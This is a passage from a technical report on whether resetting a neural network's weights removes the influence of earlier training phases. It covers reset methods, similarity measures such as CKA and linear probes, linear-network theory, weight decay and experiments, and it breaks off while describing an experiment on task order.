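# Does Resetting a Neural Network's Weights Erase the Influence of Earlier Training?

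## What is a weight reset, and what can it show?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function does something useful, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Engineers often train a network in several phases, with different data each time. A weight reset replaces some or all of the weights with random values between two phases. Some people reset weights because a previously trained network can learn new data less well than a fresh one. Resets are also an experimental tool. If a reset network still differs systematically from a fresh one after both go through the same second phase of training, something from the first phase survived the reset, and the experimenter can look for it in whatever was kept.

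In this report, the first phase is the training whose influence is in doubt, and the second phase is the training that comes after it. A network's training history consists of the data, their order and the updates made before the current phase.

### Weights, training and representations

A neural network's weights are arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. The pattern of activations a layer produces over many inputs is its representation of those inputs. Two photographs of cats may have few pixels in common and still produce similar activations in a late layer.

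A network's weights start with random values before training. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, write this as $\theta_d^0 \sim \mathcal{P}_d$, where $\theta_d^0$ is the initial weights of layer $d$ and $\mathcal{P}_d$ is the fixed distribution they are sampled from, which depends on the layer's type and its number of inputs and outputs. A number called the seed determines the sample, so two runs with different seeds start from different weights of the same general size.

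Training works by gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the network is on a small batch of examples. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest, and the optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Most modern optimisers use running averages of past gradients as well as the current gradient.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a network on new data, usually for a narrower purpose. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual method for image networks, which copies the first $n$ layers of a trained network into a new one, sets the remaining layers' weights randomly, and trains the new network on the new task. The experimenter may let the copied layers keep learning or freeze them so that their weights don't change.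 A warm start begins the second phase from all the old weights, with no reset. The donor is the network that supplies weights from the first phase. The natural comparison is a baseline network with the same architecture, trained only in the second phase, from random weights.

### The parts of a language model

Many of the recent experiments use language models, which rely on a tokenizer to cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) gives the example of "dreaming", which becomes "dream" and "ing". Tokenizers are usually trained on text separately from the model, and two tokenizers trained on different text will have different vocabularies.

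The model looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one list of numbers per token. These lists then pass through a stack of layers called the transformer body. Each layer has two components (*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, 2025). Attention heads bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then processes each position separately. An output layer converts the final numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), the model is given "The capital of Germany is" and should put most of the probability on "Berlin", much less on "Bonn" and even less on "Paris".

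Perplexity is a standard score for such models, as *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) notes. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 70 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 70 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Because the average runs over tokens, perplexities from different tokenizers are not directly comparable.

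### Where the past can sit

Path dependence is how sensitive the finished network is to the details of its training process. If it is high, a small early change, such as reordering the examples, can alter how the final network handles unfamiliar inputs. If it is low, the final data and the objective largely determine the result. Some training processes are probably far more path-dependent than others, so there is little reason to expect one answer for all of machine learning.

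Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, define a related property of single steps. A procedure has training memory at step $t$ if the next update depends on more than the current weights and the current batch:

$$P(\Delta\theta_t \mid \theta_t, b_t, \mathcal{H}_t) \neq P(\Delta\theta_t \mid \theta_t, b_t).$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights, $b_t$ for the batch, $\Delta\theta_t$ for the update and $\mathcal{H}_t$ for everything that came before. Taken literally, the formula leaves out the most obvious store of history, because the weights appear on both sides of it. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis include the route through weight space in their taxonomy anyway. Their reason is that updates do not commute: a step on batch A and then one on batch B generally leads to a different point than B followed by A, even with an optimiser that keeps no records. Putting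 their taxonomy together with the weights themselves gives this list of places to look:

- the weights, which are the result of every earlier update;
- the optimiser's state, meaning its running averages of past gradients, whose influence fades at a rate that its settings determine;
- normalisation statistics, such as the running mean and variance of activations that a batch-normalisation layer collects during training and uses afterwards;
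- the data order, including any scheme that shows some examples more often because the network did badly on them earlier;
- teachers and buffers, such as a slowly updated copy of the network that supplies training targets, or a queue of activations from previous batches.

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis also point out that training memory depends on what one counts as the current state. If the state includes all of these components, then by construction the next update doesn't depend on anything earlier.

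Suppose an experimenter draws every weight afresh, clears the optimiser, restarts the normalisation statistics, empties the buffers and uses second-phase data that don't depend on the first phase. The second phase then begins in a state with exactly the same probability distribution as the baseline's, and the two distributions still match after every update. Individual runs will still differ because their random draws differ, but those differences can't depend on the first phase. This follows from the setup, so an experiment that did find an influence from the first phase would only show that the reset was less complete than the experimenter believed.

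Experiments still have to show what happens when some of the weights are kept. They also have to show whether earlier training can influence the second phase through something other than the weights, for instance because engineers used the first network to select or write the new training data.

### Kinds of reset

A full reset draws all weights from the initial distribution. If a fully reset network still differs from the baseline by more than chance, the cause lies outside the weights, and the list above gives places to look for it.

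A partial reset re-draws some weights and keeps the rest. With language models, this is often necessary. A popular experiment adds a short first phase, called pre-pretraining, in which the model trains on synthetic data, such as strings of brackets, before its ordinary training on text. Brackets and English need different vocabularies, so the embedding table has to change. *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical procedure between the phases, which is to re-draw the embeddings and the output layer, clear the optimiser's state, start a new learning-rate schedule, and carry over only the transformer body. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) uses the same procedure but also trains a new tokenizer for each phase, even when both phases are in English. Any benefit that remains from the first phase must then come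 from the body.

Experimenters can also reset smaller parts of a network, down to single attention heads. Fittschen and colleagues re-draw selected parts of the donor and keep everything else. They also copy the selected parts into an otherwise random network, which they call grafting. Re-drawing a part tests whether it is necessary for the donor's advantage, while grafting it tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can lead to very different conclusions about the same part, as the layer-by-layer evidence below shows.

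A reset also involves choosing which random values to put in. Zhang and colleagues distinguish re-initialisation, which returns a layer to the exact values it had before training, from re-randomisation, which draws new values from the same distribution. Both remove what the layer learned, but they have quite different effects on the rest of the network.

Statistics-preserving resets test whether earlier training helps simply because it leaves the weights at a typical size from which a network learns faster, regardless of what the first phase was about. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) uses two scrambled versions of a trained network. The first fills each block of weights with random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the learned ones. The second shuffles the learned values within each block, which keeps their distribution exactly but destroys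 their arrangement. If a scrambled network kept the trained network's whole advantage, that would suggest the advantage came from scale, while losing it would suggest it came from arrangement. *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026) uses the opposite control, keeping the learned arrangement but multiplying each layer's weights by a single factor to return their overall size to its initial value.

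Finally, a reset can be a matter of degree. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, shrink every weight towards zero and add noise:

$$\theta_i^{\text{new}} = \lambda\,\theta_i^{\text{old}} + p, \qquad p \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad 0<\lambda<1.$$

With $\lambda$ near 1 and little noise, this method is almost a warm start, and with $\lambda$ near 0 it approaches a new random initialisation. It was designed to help networks that generalise badly after a warm start. It is less informative as a diagnostic than a partial reset because it shrinks all the weights at once, so it cannot show where in the network the influence of earlier training lies.

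### Measuring what is left

The simplest measure of influence is a difference in performance. For language models, Fittschen and colleagues express it as a share of the gain:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{baseline}} - \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{model}}}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{baseline}} - \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{donor}}} \times 100\%.$$

The baseline, which has no earlier training, scores 0%, and the intact donor scores 100%. In one experiment, the baseline reached a perplexity of 88.4 after 30 million words of second-phase training, and the donor reached 70.9. A third network, with one small mechanism written in by hand, reached 70.5. Its share of the donor's advantage over the baseline is $(88.4-70.5)/(88.4-70.9) = 17.9/17.5$, or about 102%. Shares can exceed 100%, and they are negative if a part-reset network does worse than the baseline. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) uses the same idea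 on a scale from 0 to 1.

When the donor is barely better than the baseline, the share means very little because it is a ratio of two small, noisy numbers. Its denominator also depends on how good the baseline is. Stern and colleagues reproduced a 5.4% perplexity improvement from pre-pretraining on synthetic patterns. When they drew the initial token embeddings from a much narrower distribution, both networks improved, but the baseline improved more and the gap closed. Part of a gain over a badly initialised baseline therefore comes from the bad initialisation.

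Performance says nothing directly about the inside of a network. The usual tool for that is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. Feed the same $n$ inputs to both networks. Let $X$ be the table of activations from a layer of the first network, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and $Y$ the same for the second. Subtract from each column its mean. Then

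$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator equals the overlap between two tables of similarities, one per network, each listing how alike every pair of inputs looks to that layer. The score is therefore high when inputs that lie close together in one network also lie close together in the other, and it runs from 0 to 1.

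CKA doesn't change when the activation space is rotated, which includes renumbering the neurons, or when all activations are scaled by the same factor. It does change when some directions are stretched more than others. Kornblith and colleagues chose this property because they proved that an index that no invertible linear transformation can change cannot distinguish representations once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, provided the activations have full rank.

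CKA is also unreliable with small samples. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) shows that when a layer has many more dimensions than there are test inputs, the ordinary estimate can approach 1 even for two unrelated random representations. A corrected estimator largely removes this problem, and according to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a corrected value near zero means no more agreement than chance. A high CKA between a reset network and its donor may therefore reflect too few test inputs rather than a surviving trace of earlier training. Even a reliable value only describes a difference. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis warn that CKA cannot show whether the optimiser, the data order or something else caused a change; the experimental design has to establish that.

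A linear probe is a more specific test of what information a layer contains. The method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The experimenter freezes the network, collects the activations $h$ of one layer, and trains a simple classifier, $\mathrm{softmax}(Ah+c)$, to predict some property of the input from them. If the classifier does well on new inputs, the layer contains that information in an easily readable form. But Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews evidence that probes can also extract a good deal from the activations of random networks, so a probe's accuracy is informative only when compared with a control. For resets, the obvious control is the baseline. A failed probe is even harder to interpret because, as *Excess Separability* (2026) stresses, it shows only that a linear classifier could not find the property at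 that particular layer.

The last measure compares the weights themselves. Take two trained networks with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, and form mixtures of them along the straight line from one to the other. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, define the barrier between the two as the highest error on that line minus the mean error at its ends:

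$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\mathcal{E}\big(\alpha W_1+(1-\alpha)W_2\big)-\tfrac12\big(\mathcal{E}(W_1)+\mathcal{E}(W_2)\big).$$

*BUMP* (2026) uses the same expression but with loss instead of error. Frankle and colleagues treat a barrier below two percentage points as no barrier.

According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), low barriers typically occur when two networks shared an early stretch of training, or when someone has reordered the neurons of one to match the other. So if two networks have no barrier between them and nobody has aligned their neurons, they probably share some history. A high barrier is much weaker evidence about history, because even networks with the same starting point can have one. Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of image networks from identical initial weights, varying only the order and random distortion of the training images, and for all but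 the smallest network the error on the line between them rose to the level of guessing. Reordering a network's neurons can also create or remove a barrier without changing the network's function.

The problem in that experiment applies to the other measures too. Networks with the same kind of past differ from each other because of the data shuffle and the random seed, and an effect of the first phase has to be distinguishable from that variation.

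### Why equal accuracy does not mean equal representations

It would be convenient if two networks that perform equally well had to work in the same way inside. Then a reset network that caught up with the baseline would have lost its past, and accuracy would be the only measurement anyone needed. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that this is false for a simple class of networks. Consider one with two layers and no nonlinear functions, so that an input $x$ gives hidden activations $h=W_1x$ and output $\hat y=W_2W_1x$. Choose any invertible matrix $Q$ and change the weights to

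$$W_1 \to QW_1, \qquad W_2 \to W_2Q^{-1}.$$

The two changes cancel, because $W_2Q^{-1}QW_1=W_2W_1$, so every output stays the same, but the hidden activations change from $h$ to $Qh$. CKA does not detect this change if $Q$ is a rotation, but it generally does if $Q$ stretches some directions more than others. Hidden representations can vary widely without changing the outputs. For example, Braun and colleagues construct a network that solves its task perfectly while its hidden representations of the items trace out the shape of an elephant. Two networks can also have identical hidden representations but compute different functions, if they share $W_1$ and differ in $W_2$.

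The algebra covers linear networks, though Braun and colleagues find the same separation in simulations of nonlinear ones. Among all the solutions to a task, however, the data completely determine the pattern of similarities between inputs in those with the smallest total weights. This pattern can also vary much less in networks that tolerate noise in their weights. Real training may push networks towards such solutions, so how much the pattern varies in practice has to be measured. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) uses CKA and fresh linear probes side by side for this reason, and finds networks with matched accuracy but different representations.

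*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) derives functional similarity from representational similarity, which seems to contradict half of this, but mostly because it uses "functional" in a different sense. It considers the task information available in a representation, whereas Braun and colleagues compare a network's actual outputs, which also depend on the layers above. Both papers agree that two networks can serve the same task equally well and still differ in what else they represent. This matters for resets because a trace of the first phase could remain in that difference without affecting accuracy.

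### When a reset hurts

If re-drawing a layer's weights ruins a network's performance, the reason is often that the neighbouring layers had adapted to the old weights and don't work well with the new ones. The drop in performance therefore doesn't, by itself, show that the layer held the knowledge.

Yosinski and colleagues isolated this effect with a control. They trained an eight-layer network on 500 classes of images, copied its first $n$ layers into a new network and froze them, gave all the layers above new random weights, and trained those upper layers on the same 500 classes. The copied layers came from a network that had already learned this task, so their features were certainly good enough for it. With one or two frozen layers, the new network did as well as the original. With three to six it did worse, most clearly at four and five, because training only the upper layers did not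 recover a good solution. When Yosinski and colleagues trained the copied layers too, the drop in performance disappeared. They call this phenomenon fragile co-adaptation.

Zhang and colleagues' two ways of resetting a layer show the same thing without any retraining. In a small, fully connected network that recognises handwritten digits, giving any one layer new random values reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Returning a layer to its own initial values greatly reduced accuracy when it was the first layer, but had very little effect for the others. Both sets of values are random and contain nothing learned from digits. The results probably differ because the rest of the network adapted to the initial values during training and was never trained with the new ones.

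The ambiguity appears in language models, where grafting a layer and re-drawing it give different results. Fittschen and colleagues grafted only the lowest layer of a donor into a random network and recovered 14% of the gain. When they re-drew the same layer in the donor, they lost 70% of the gain. These figures cannot both be the fraction of the donor's useful knowledge that the layer holds. They are compatible if later parts of the donor need the layer's output to work, so that re-drawing it disables them as well.

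One way to reduce the ambiguity is to run the test in both directions, as Fittschen and colleagues do, and compare the results against random heads from the same layers. Another is to repair the connections around the changed part before testing. *Lost but not erased* (2026) moves layers between speech models with different language histories, then trains only the connections at the edges of the transplanted block for 2,000 steps in the later language before testing how fast the model relearns the earlier one. But each extra step of training may also rebuild some of what the reset removed, and after enough steps, a part that did hold the first phase's influence will look as if it never mattered.

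## Why would the past persist when the training data change?

A network often has more weights than a small second-phase dataset can determine, so many settings of the weights fit the new data equally well. Which setting training reaches depends partly on where it starts, and after a warm start or a partial reset, the starting weights still contain results of the first phase. This is easiest to see in a linear model, where the effect can be calculated exactly.

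### What the new data leave free

Consider a model that predicts $w^\top x$ for an input $x$. Put the second-phase inputs in the rows of a matrix $X$ and their targets in $y$. With more weights than independent inputs, infinitely many $w$ can satisfy $Xw=y$. The gradient of the squared error is $2X^\top(Xw-y)$, which is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so gradient descent never moves the weights in a direction perpendicular to all of those inputs. From starting weights $w_0$ and with small enough steps, it converges to

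$$w_\infty = w_0 + X^{+}(y - Xw_0).$$

The pseudoinverse $X^{+}$ turns the prediction errors into the smallest change of weights that corrects them. The result is the solution nearest to $w_0$, as Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) explain in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* Training on the new data never changes the part of $w_0$ that those data do not constrain. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) shows that the updates stay within the span of the inputs for a broad range of losses, so this is not limited to squared error.

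Let a model have two weights, and let the second phase have one training example with input $(1,1)$ and target 2, so that fitting it requires $w_1+w_2=2$. The gradient is the same for both weights, so every step changes them by the same amount and $w_1-w_2$ stays constant. Fresh weights of $(0,0)$ end at $(1,1)$. If the first phase left $(3,1)$, the sum is 2 too high, so both weights fall by 1 and training ends at $(2,0)$. The table also includes resetting $w_1$ alone and halving both weights.

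| Treatment before the second phase | Starting weights | Final weights | Prediction on $(1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh weights (baseline) | $(0,0)$ | $(1,1)$ | 1 |
| Warm start | $(3,1)$ | $(2,0)$ | 2 |
| Reset $w_1$ only | $(0,1)$ | $(0.5,1.5)$ | 0.5 |
| Halve both weights | $(1.5,0.5)$ | $(1.5,0.5)$ | 1.5 |

All four models predict exactly 2 on the training input, so they have the same second-phase loss, but their predictions differ on the input $(1,0)$. The warm start predicts 1 more than the baseline. Halving the weights reduces this gap to 0.5 because it also halves the difference between the weights. Resetting $w_1$ puts the prediction 0.5 below the baseline, so the first phase still affects the prediction, but in the opposite direction.

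Resetting the other weight is worse. From $(3,0)$, training ends at $(2.5,-0.5)$ and the prediction is 2.5, which is further from the baseline than with no reset at all. What persists in this model is a relation between two weights, and re-drawing one of them changes the relation without removing it. (With random fresh weights, the baseline would keep an unconstrained part too, but one unrelated to the first phase.)

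Whether the trace helps depends on the new task. Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, give the expected squared error on new inputs after a warm start as

$$\left\lVert \Sigma^{1/2}P_\perp(\theta_T-\theta_S)\right\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta_S$ and $\theta_T$ are the true weights of the first and second tasks, $P_\perp$ keeps only the directions that the second-phase data leave free, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the inputs. This assumes noiseless labels and a first phase that learned its task perfectly. The old weights cause no error in directions where the tasks agree, or where inputs never vary. If the correct weights for the second task were $(2,0)$, the warm start in the example would be exactly right and the baseline wrong; if they were $(1,1)$, it would be the other way round.

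### Weight decay as forgetting

More data can remove the trace of earlier training. A second training example, with input $(1,-1)$ and target 0, leaves $(1,1)$ as the only solution. Training reaches it from any starting point because the loss is now strictly convex, curving upwards in every direction. But convergence can be slow. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature $h$, each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the remaining distance by $1-\eta h$. If one direction has a thousandth of the curvature of another, the trace takes roughly a thousand times as long to fade along the flatter one. In a short second phase of training, a weakly constrained direction can therefore behave much like an unconstrained one.

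Weight decay adds curvature everywhere. At each step it subtracts a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of every weight, where $\lambda$ is the decay rate, on top of the ordinary gradient update. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) treats the equivalent penalty in linear regression: the minimum becomes unique, gradient descent reaches it from any start, and for small $\lambda$ it lies close to the solution that training from zero would find. In the example, the difference between the weights after $t$ steps is

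$$w_1-w_2 = 2\,(1-\eta\lambda)^t.$$

With $\eta\lambda=0.01$, it halves in about 69 steps and falls to 1% after about 460. The sum $w_1+w_2$ stays just under 2 because the training example keeps pulling it back up.

Values used in practice are often much smaller. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) write in *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* that a decay rate of 0.1 is the common default in language-model pretraining. With a learning rate of 0.0003, for instance, the product is 0.00003 and the half-life is about 23,000 steps. After a second phase of 5,000 steps, 86% of an unconstrained part would remain. So weight decay alone is not a good reason to assume that a network has lost the influence of its earlier training.

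*Learning to Forget* (Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber, 2026) explicitly treats decay as a forgetting mechanism, with a memory horizon of about one over the per-step decay (100 steps in the example above). The paper introduces an algorithm that adjusts the decay of each weight separately. In one linear task, only five of the 20 inputs mattered, and their effects reversed from time to time. The algorithm settled on a per-step decay near 0.9 for the irrelevant inputs and about 0.02 for the relevant ones. Using a single rate for the whole network means compromising between such values.

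Which layer decays can also matter. In another of their experiments, a network classified handwritten characters while the labels changed places every 2,500 images. Gradient descent averaged 25.8% accuracy without decay and 80.1% with a well-chosen fixed decay on the final layer alone. A plausible explanation is that the lower layers' features stayed useful and only the final layer's mapping from features to labels was out of date.

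In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained ResNets, a common type of deep image network, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. They varied the scale of the random initial weights to measure how much it affected final accuracy. With plain stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0% across scales, although the networks fitted at least 99.5% of the training images at every scale. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) left this spread essentially unchanged.

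Das and colleagues propose a clock for weight decay, calculated as the decay rate times the sum of all learning rates. At a higher learning rate, a clock value of about 0.94 left a spread of 17.4 percentage points, while about 4.7 brought it below one point. (These values ignore the gradual lowering of the learning rate during training.) Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's step separately, left only 4.3 points without any weight decay, so weight decay is not the only thing that reduces dependence on the initial scale. The experiment supports the clock, but the initial scale is a much cruder kind of past than a trained network's features, so the result doesn't show that learned structure disappears on the same schedule.

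### What non-linearity adds

The past can persist in a non-linear network even when the data determine its outputs completely. The smallest case that Das and colleagues analyse has two weights, $a$ and $b$, one per layer, and predicts $abx$. Suppose that the data require $ab=2$. There are infinitely many solutions, on two separate curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight:

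$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=2x(abx-y)\,b,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=2x(abx-y)\,a.$$

Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, $a^2$ and $b^2$ therefore change at the same rate, so $a^2-b^2$ stays constant. Training from $(1,1)$ ends at about $(1.41,1.41)$, while training from $(3,1)$ ends at about $(2.91,0.69)$. The two trained networks compute the same function.

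Their different histories would affect how fast they learn in a third phase. The product $ab$ changes at a rate proportional to $a^2+b^2$, which is 4 in one network and about 8.9 in the other, so the same error would initially change the second network's function more than twice as fast. Earlier training can therefore affect learning in the next phase even if it has no visible effect on performance at the end of the current one. Weight decay shrinks this imbalance exponentially. The finite steps of ordinary gradient descent also shrink it, but much more slowly when the learning rate is low.

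Non-linearity also makes the order of the data matter more. In linear regression, the order of updates affects the weights during training, but once training has fitted all the examples, every order ends at the same solution, the one nearest the initial weights. Non-linear networks have no such guarantee. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis note that runs from identical initial weights can converge to networks that compute different functions.

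Inactive units can also preserve the effects of earlier training. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs $\max(0,w^\top x)$. If $w^\top x$ is negative for every second-phase input, the unit's output and gradient are both zero, so its weights stay as they were after the first phase. The unit may still respond to other inputs later. Weight decay, if used, shrinks the weights but doesn't change the sign of $w^\top x$, so the unit stays inactive unless changes in lower layers alter its inputs. LeakyReLU units avoid this problem because they let a small signal through when $w^\top x$ is negative. The comparison of the two types below tests how much this matters.

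### Which part of the past survives

In the plain linear model, the unconstrained part of the old weights survives exactly. More layers can change this, even if the network as a whole still computes a linear function. Shachaf and colleagues prove that a linear network with $L$ layers ends the second phase at

$$\beta_\infty=\left(\frac{\lVert\beta_\infty\rVert}{\lVert\theta_S\rVert}\right)^{\frac{L-1}{L}}P_\perp\theta_S+P_\parallel\theta_T,$$

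where $\beta$ is the product of all the layers and $P_\parallel$ keeps the directions that the data do constrain. The unconstrained part keeps its direction but changes its length. With the history $(3,1)$ from the earlier example, a one-layer model predicts 2 on the input $(1,0)$, a two-layer network about 1.75, and an infinitely deep one 1.5. The infinitely deep network has in effect rescaled the whole old solution to fit the new data. The proof requires perfect learning in the first phase and a particular balance between the layers before it, which holds approximately if the original weights are close to zero.

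Under the same assumptions, Shachaf and colleagues prove that if the first layer is frozen after the first phase, the network can then learn only multiples of its old function, however much new data it is trained on. Because the initial weights are near zero, the frozen layer passes on only one direction of the input, so giving the layers above it new weights would not help. Larger initial weights would be one way to avoid the problem.

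A diagonal network gives each input its own path. The coefficient of input $i$ is the product of two weights, $\beta_i=u_iv_i$, and the prediction is $\sum_i\beta_ix_i$. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, start the second phase from the complete old predictor $\beta^0$ and let the difference in size between the two layers go to zero. To leading order, gradient flow then selects, among all the solutions that fit the new data, the one that minimises

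$$\sum_{j\notin S}|\beta_j|+\sum_{i\in S}\Big(|\beta_i|-\operatorname{sign}(\beta_i^0)\,\beta_i\Big),$$

where $S$ is the set of inputs that the old network used. A coefficient on a newly used input costs its absolute value. An old coefficient costs nothing if it keeps its sign and twice its absolute value if it reverses. So the choice of inputs and their signs persist, but the sizes of the old coefficients have no effect at this order.

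With the same constraint $w_1+w_2=2$ but a history of $(300,0)$, the plain linear model ends at $(151,-149)$, while the diagonal network ends at $(2,0)$, exactly as it would from $(3,0)$. The network's second path hardly moves because both weights on that path are near zero and each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight.

This bias can save data. For noiseless targets and independent Gaussian inputs, Declèves and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the network recovers the correct coefficients if the number of examples satisfies

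$$n\ge C\big(s+f_0+m\log d+\ln(1/\delta)\big).$$

Here $d$ is the number of inputs, $s$ the number that matter, $f_0$ the number of irrelevant inputs carried over from the first phase, and $m$ the number of relevant inputs that the old network lacked or used with the wrong sign. Suppose 50 of 10,000 inputs matter. Ignoring $\delta$ and the constant $C$, the bound is about 96 if the old network already used 45 of them correctly and no irrelevant ones, and about 510 if it used none. With noisy targets, training has to stop early, and irrelevant inputs from the first phase may remain. Declèves and colleagues say that a larger sample cannot in general remove this limitation.

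Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, study a diagonal network after something much closer to a partial reset. They keep the hidden weights, replace all the output weights with a constant $\gamma$, and balance a positive and a negative path for each input so that the network outputs zero at the start of the second phase. Judged by its outputs, it has lost everything. Yet the solution it then learns can still depend on the first phase, through one number per input:

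$$k_i=\left(2c(1+r)\Big(1+\sqrt{1+(\hat\beta_i/c)^2}\Big)+\gamma^2\right)^2.$$

The larger $k_i$ is, the more cheaply the network can use input $i$. The old coefficient is $\hat\beta_i$, $c$ measures the overall size of the weights before the first phase, and $r$, between $-1$ and 1, is positive if the hidden weights were then larger than the output weights. The formula leads to four regimes:

- With small $c$, $r$ near 1 and small $\gamma$, the network reuses inputs in proportion to their old coefficients.
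- With $r$ near $-1$ and small $\gamma$, it prefers solutions that use few inputs, regardless of the first phase.
- With very large $c$ or $\gamma$, it spreads its weights widely, again regardless of the first phase.
- In between, it combines some reuse with some preference for few inputs, though it cannot have both at full strength.

In the worked example, with history $(3,1)$, $r=1$ and $c$ close to zero, the prediction on $(1,0)$ is 1.5 if $\gamma=0$ and about 1.17 if $\gamma=4$, and it approaches the baseline's prediction of 1 as $\gamma$ grows. The experimenter keeps the same hidden weights each time, so how much a partial reset removes can depend on the size of the new weights as well as on which old ones remain.

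There is also a proof for a network with ReLU units, in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026). It assumes that the first phase has found $m$ of the $m+1$ features that the new task needs, and has left one spare unit with very small weights. In the limit where the output layer learns infinitely faster than the hidden layer, the spare unit learns the missing feature while the old features stay in place. The number of examples needed grows with the number of inputs but not with $m$. The spare unit moves first because the speed at which a unit changes direction is inversely proportional to the square of the length of its weight vector. The proof also assumes Gaussian inputs, mutually perpendicular features and many more inputs than features, which makes it likely that the spare unit starts where it won't get stuck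 in a poor solution.

### How far these models are from real networks

Diagonal networks leave out much of what makes deep learning difficult. Each input has its own path, whereas the units of a real network share their inputs and build on one another. The theorems about diagonal networks also assume infinitely small steps and, except for the early-stopping results, training until the error is zero. Anguita and colleagues prove which solution their network selects, but they predict its error with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and check those predictions against simulations.

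They also tried the same changes of scale on a ResNet, which they trained on 98 classes of photographs and then fine-tuned on two others, with fifty random splits. Making the early layers smaller before the first phase improved accuracy on the new classes, while making all the weights larger reduced it. Shrinking the final layer between the phases helped for intermediate numbers of examples. The directions of these effects agree with the theory, although individual settings of the early layers did not always rank consistently. The experiment is a fairly loose test because it did not control how many features the old and new classes shared.

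The usual training method can also destroy what the theorems preserve. Boursier and Flammarion ran simulations with 20 old features, 500 inputs and 4,000 examples. Training all layers at the same learning rate fitted the new data almost perfectly but distorted the old features, and the network did worse on unseen examples than when the hidden layer learned much more slowly. The 4,000 examples could not determine the 10,500 hidden weights, which left ample room for the old features to persist. They were distorted anyway because training a non-linear network can also move weights that don't need to move.

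Comparing the number of weights with the number of examples is even less informative for large language models, which are often pretrained on more tokens than they have weights. The data may then leave few directions in weight space entirely free. The first phase's influence could still persist through weakly constrained directions, separate solutions or different internal arrangements of the same function, but the linear theory doesn't predict how large those effects would be.

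## Do networks with different pasts become alike when trained on the same data?

Networks with different pasts usually reach similar accuracy after training on the same data for long enough, but their representations can stay measurably different. Experiments that don't reset the weights show how much of the past a reset would have to remove. The remaining difference is harder to attribute to what the networks learned earlier, because two networks can also end up far apart when their pasts differ by a single weight.

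### Opposite task orders, then the same data

Mutlu trained pairs of small convolutional networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started from the same random weights. In the first phase, one network trained on the digits 0–4 for ten epochs and then on 5–9 for ten more, while its partner trained on the two groups in the opposite order. In the second phase, both trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same batches. Mutlu cleared the optimiser's state between the phases but kept the weights. Without the shared second phase, the comparison would mostly have shown that each network was better at the digits it had trained on last.

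A pair counted as matched at the first checkpoint where both networks had at least 97% test accuracy and the gap between them was at most 0.2 percentage points. Mutlu measured the internal difference with a history score,

$$H = 1-\frac{\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{conv2}}+\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{fc1}}}{2},$$

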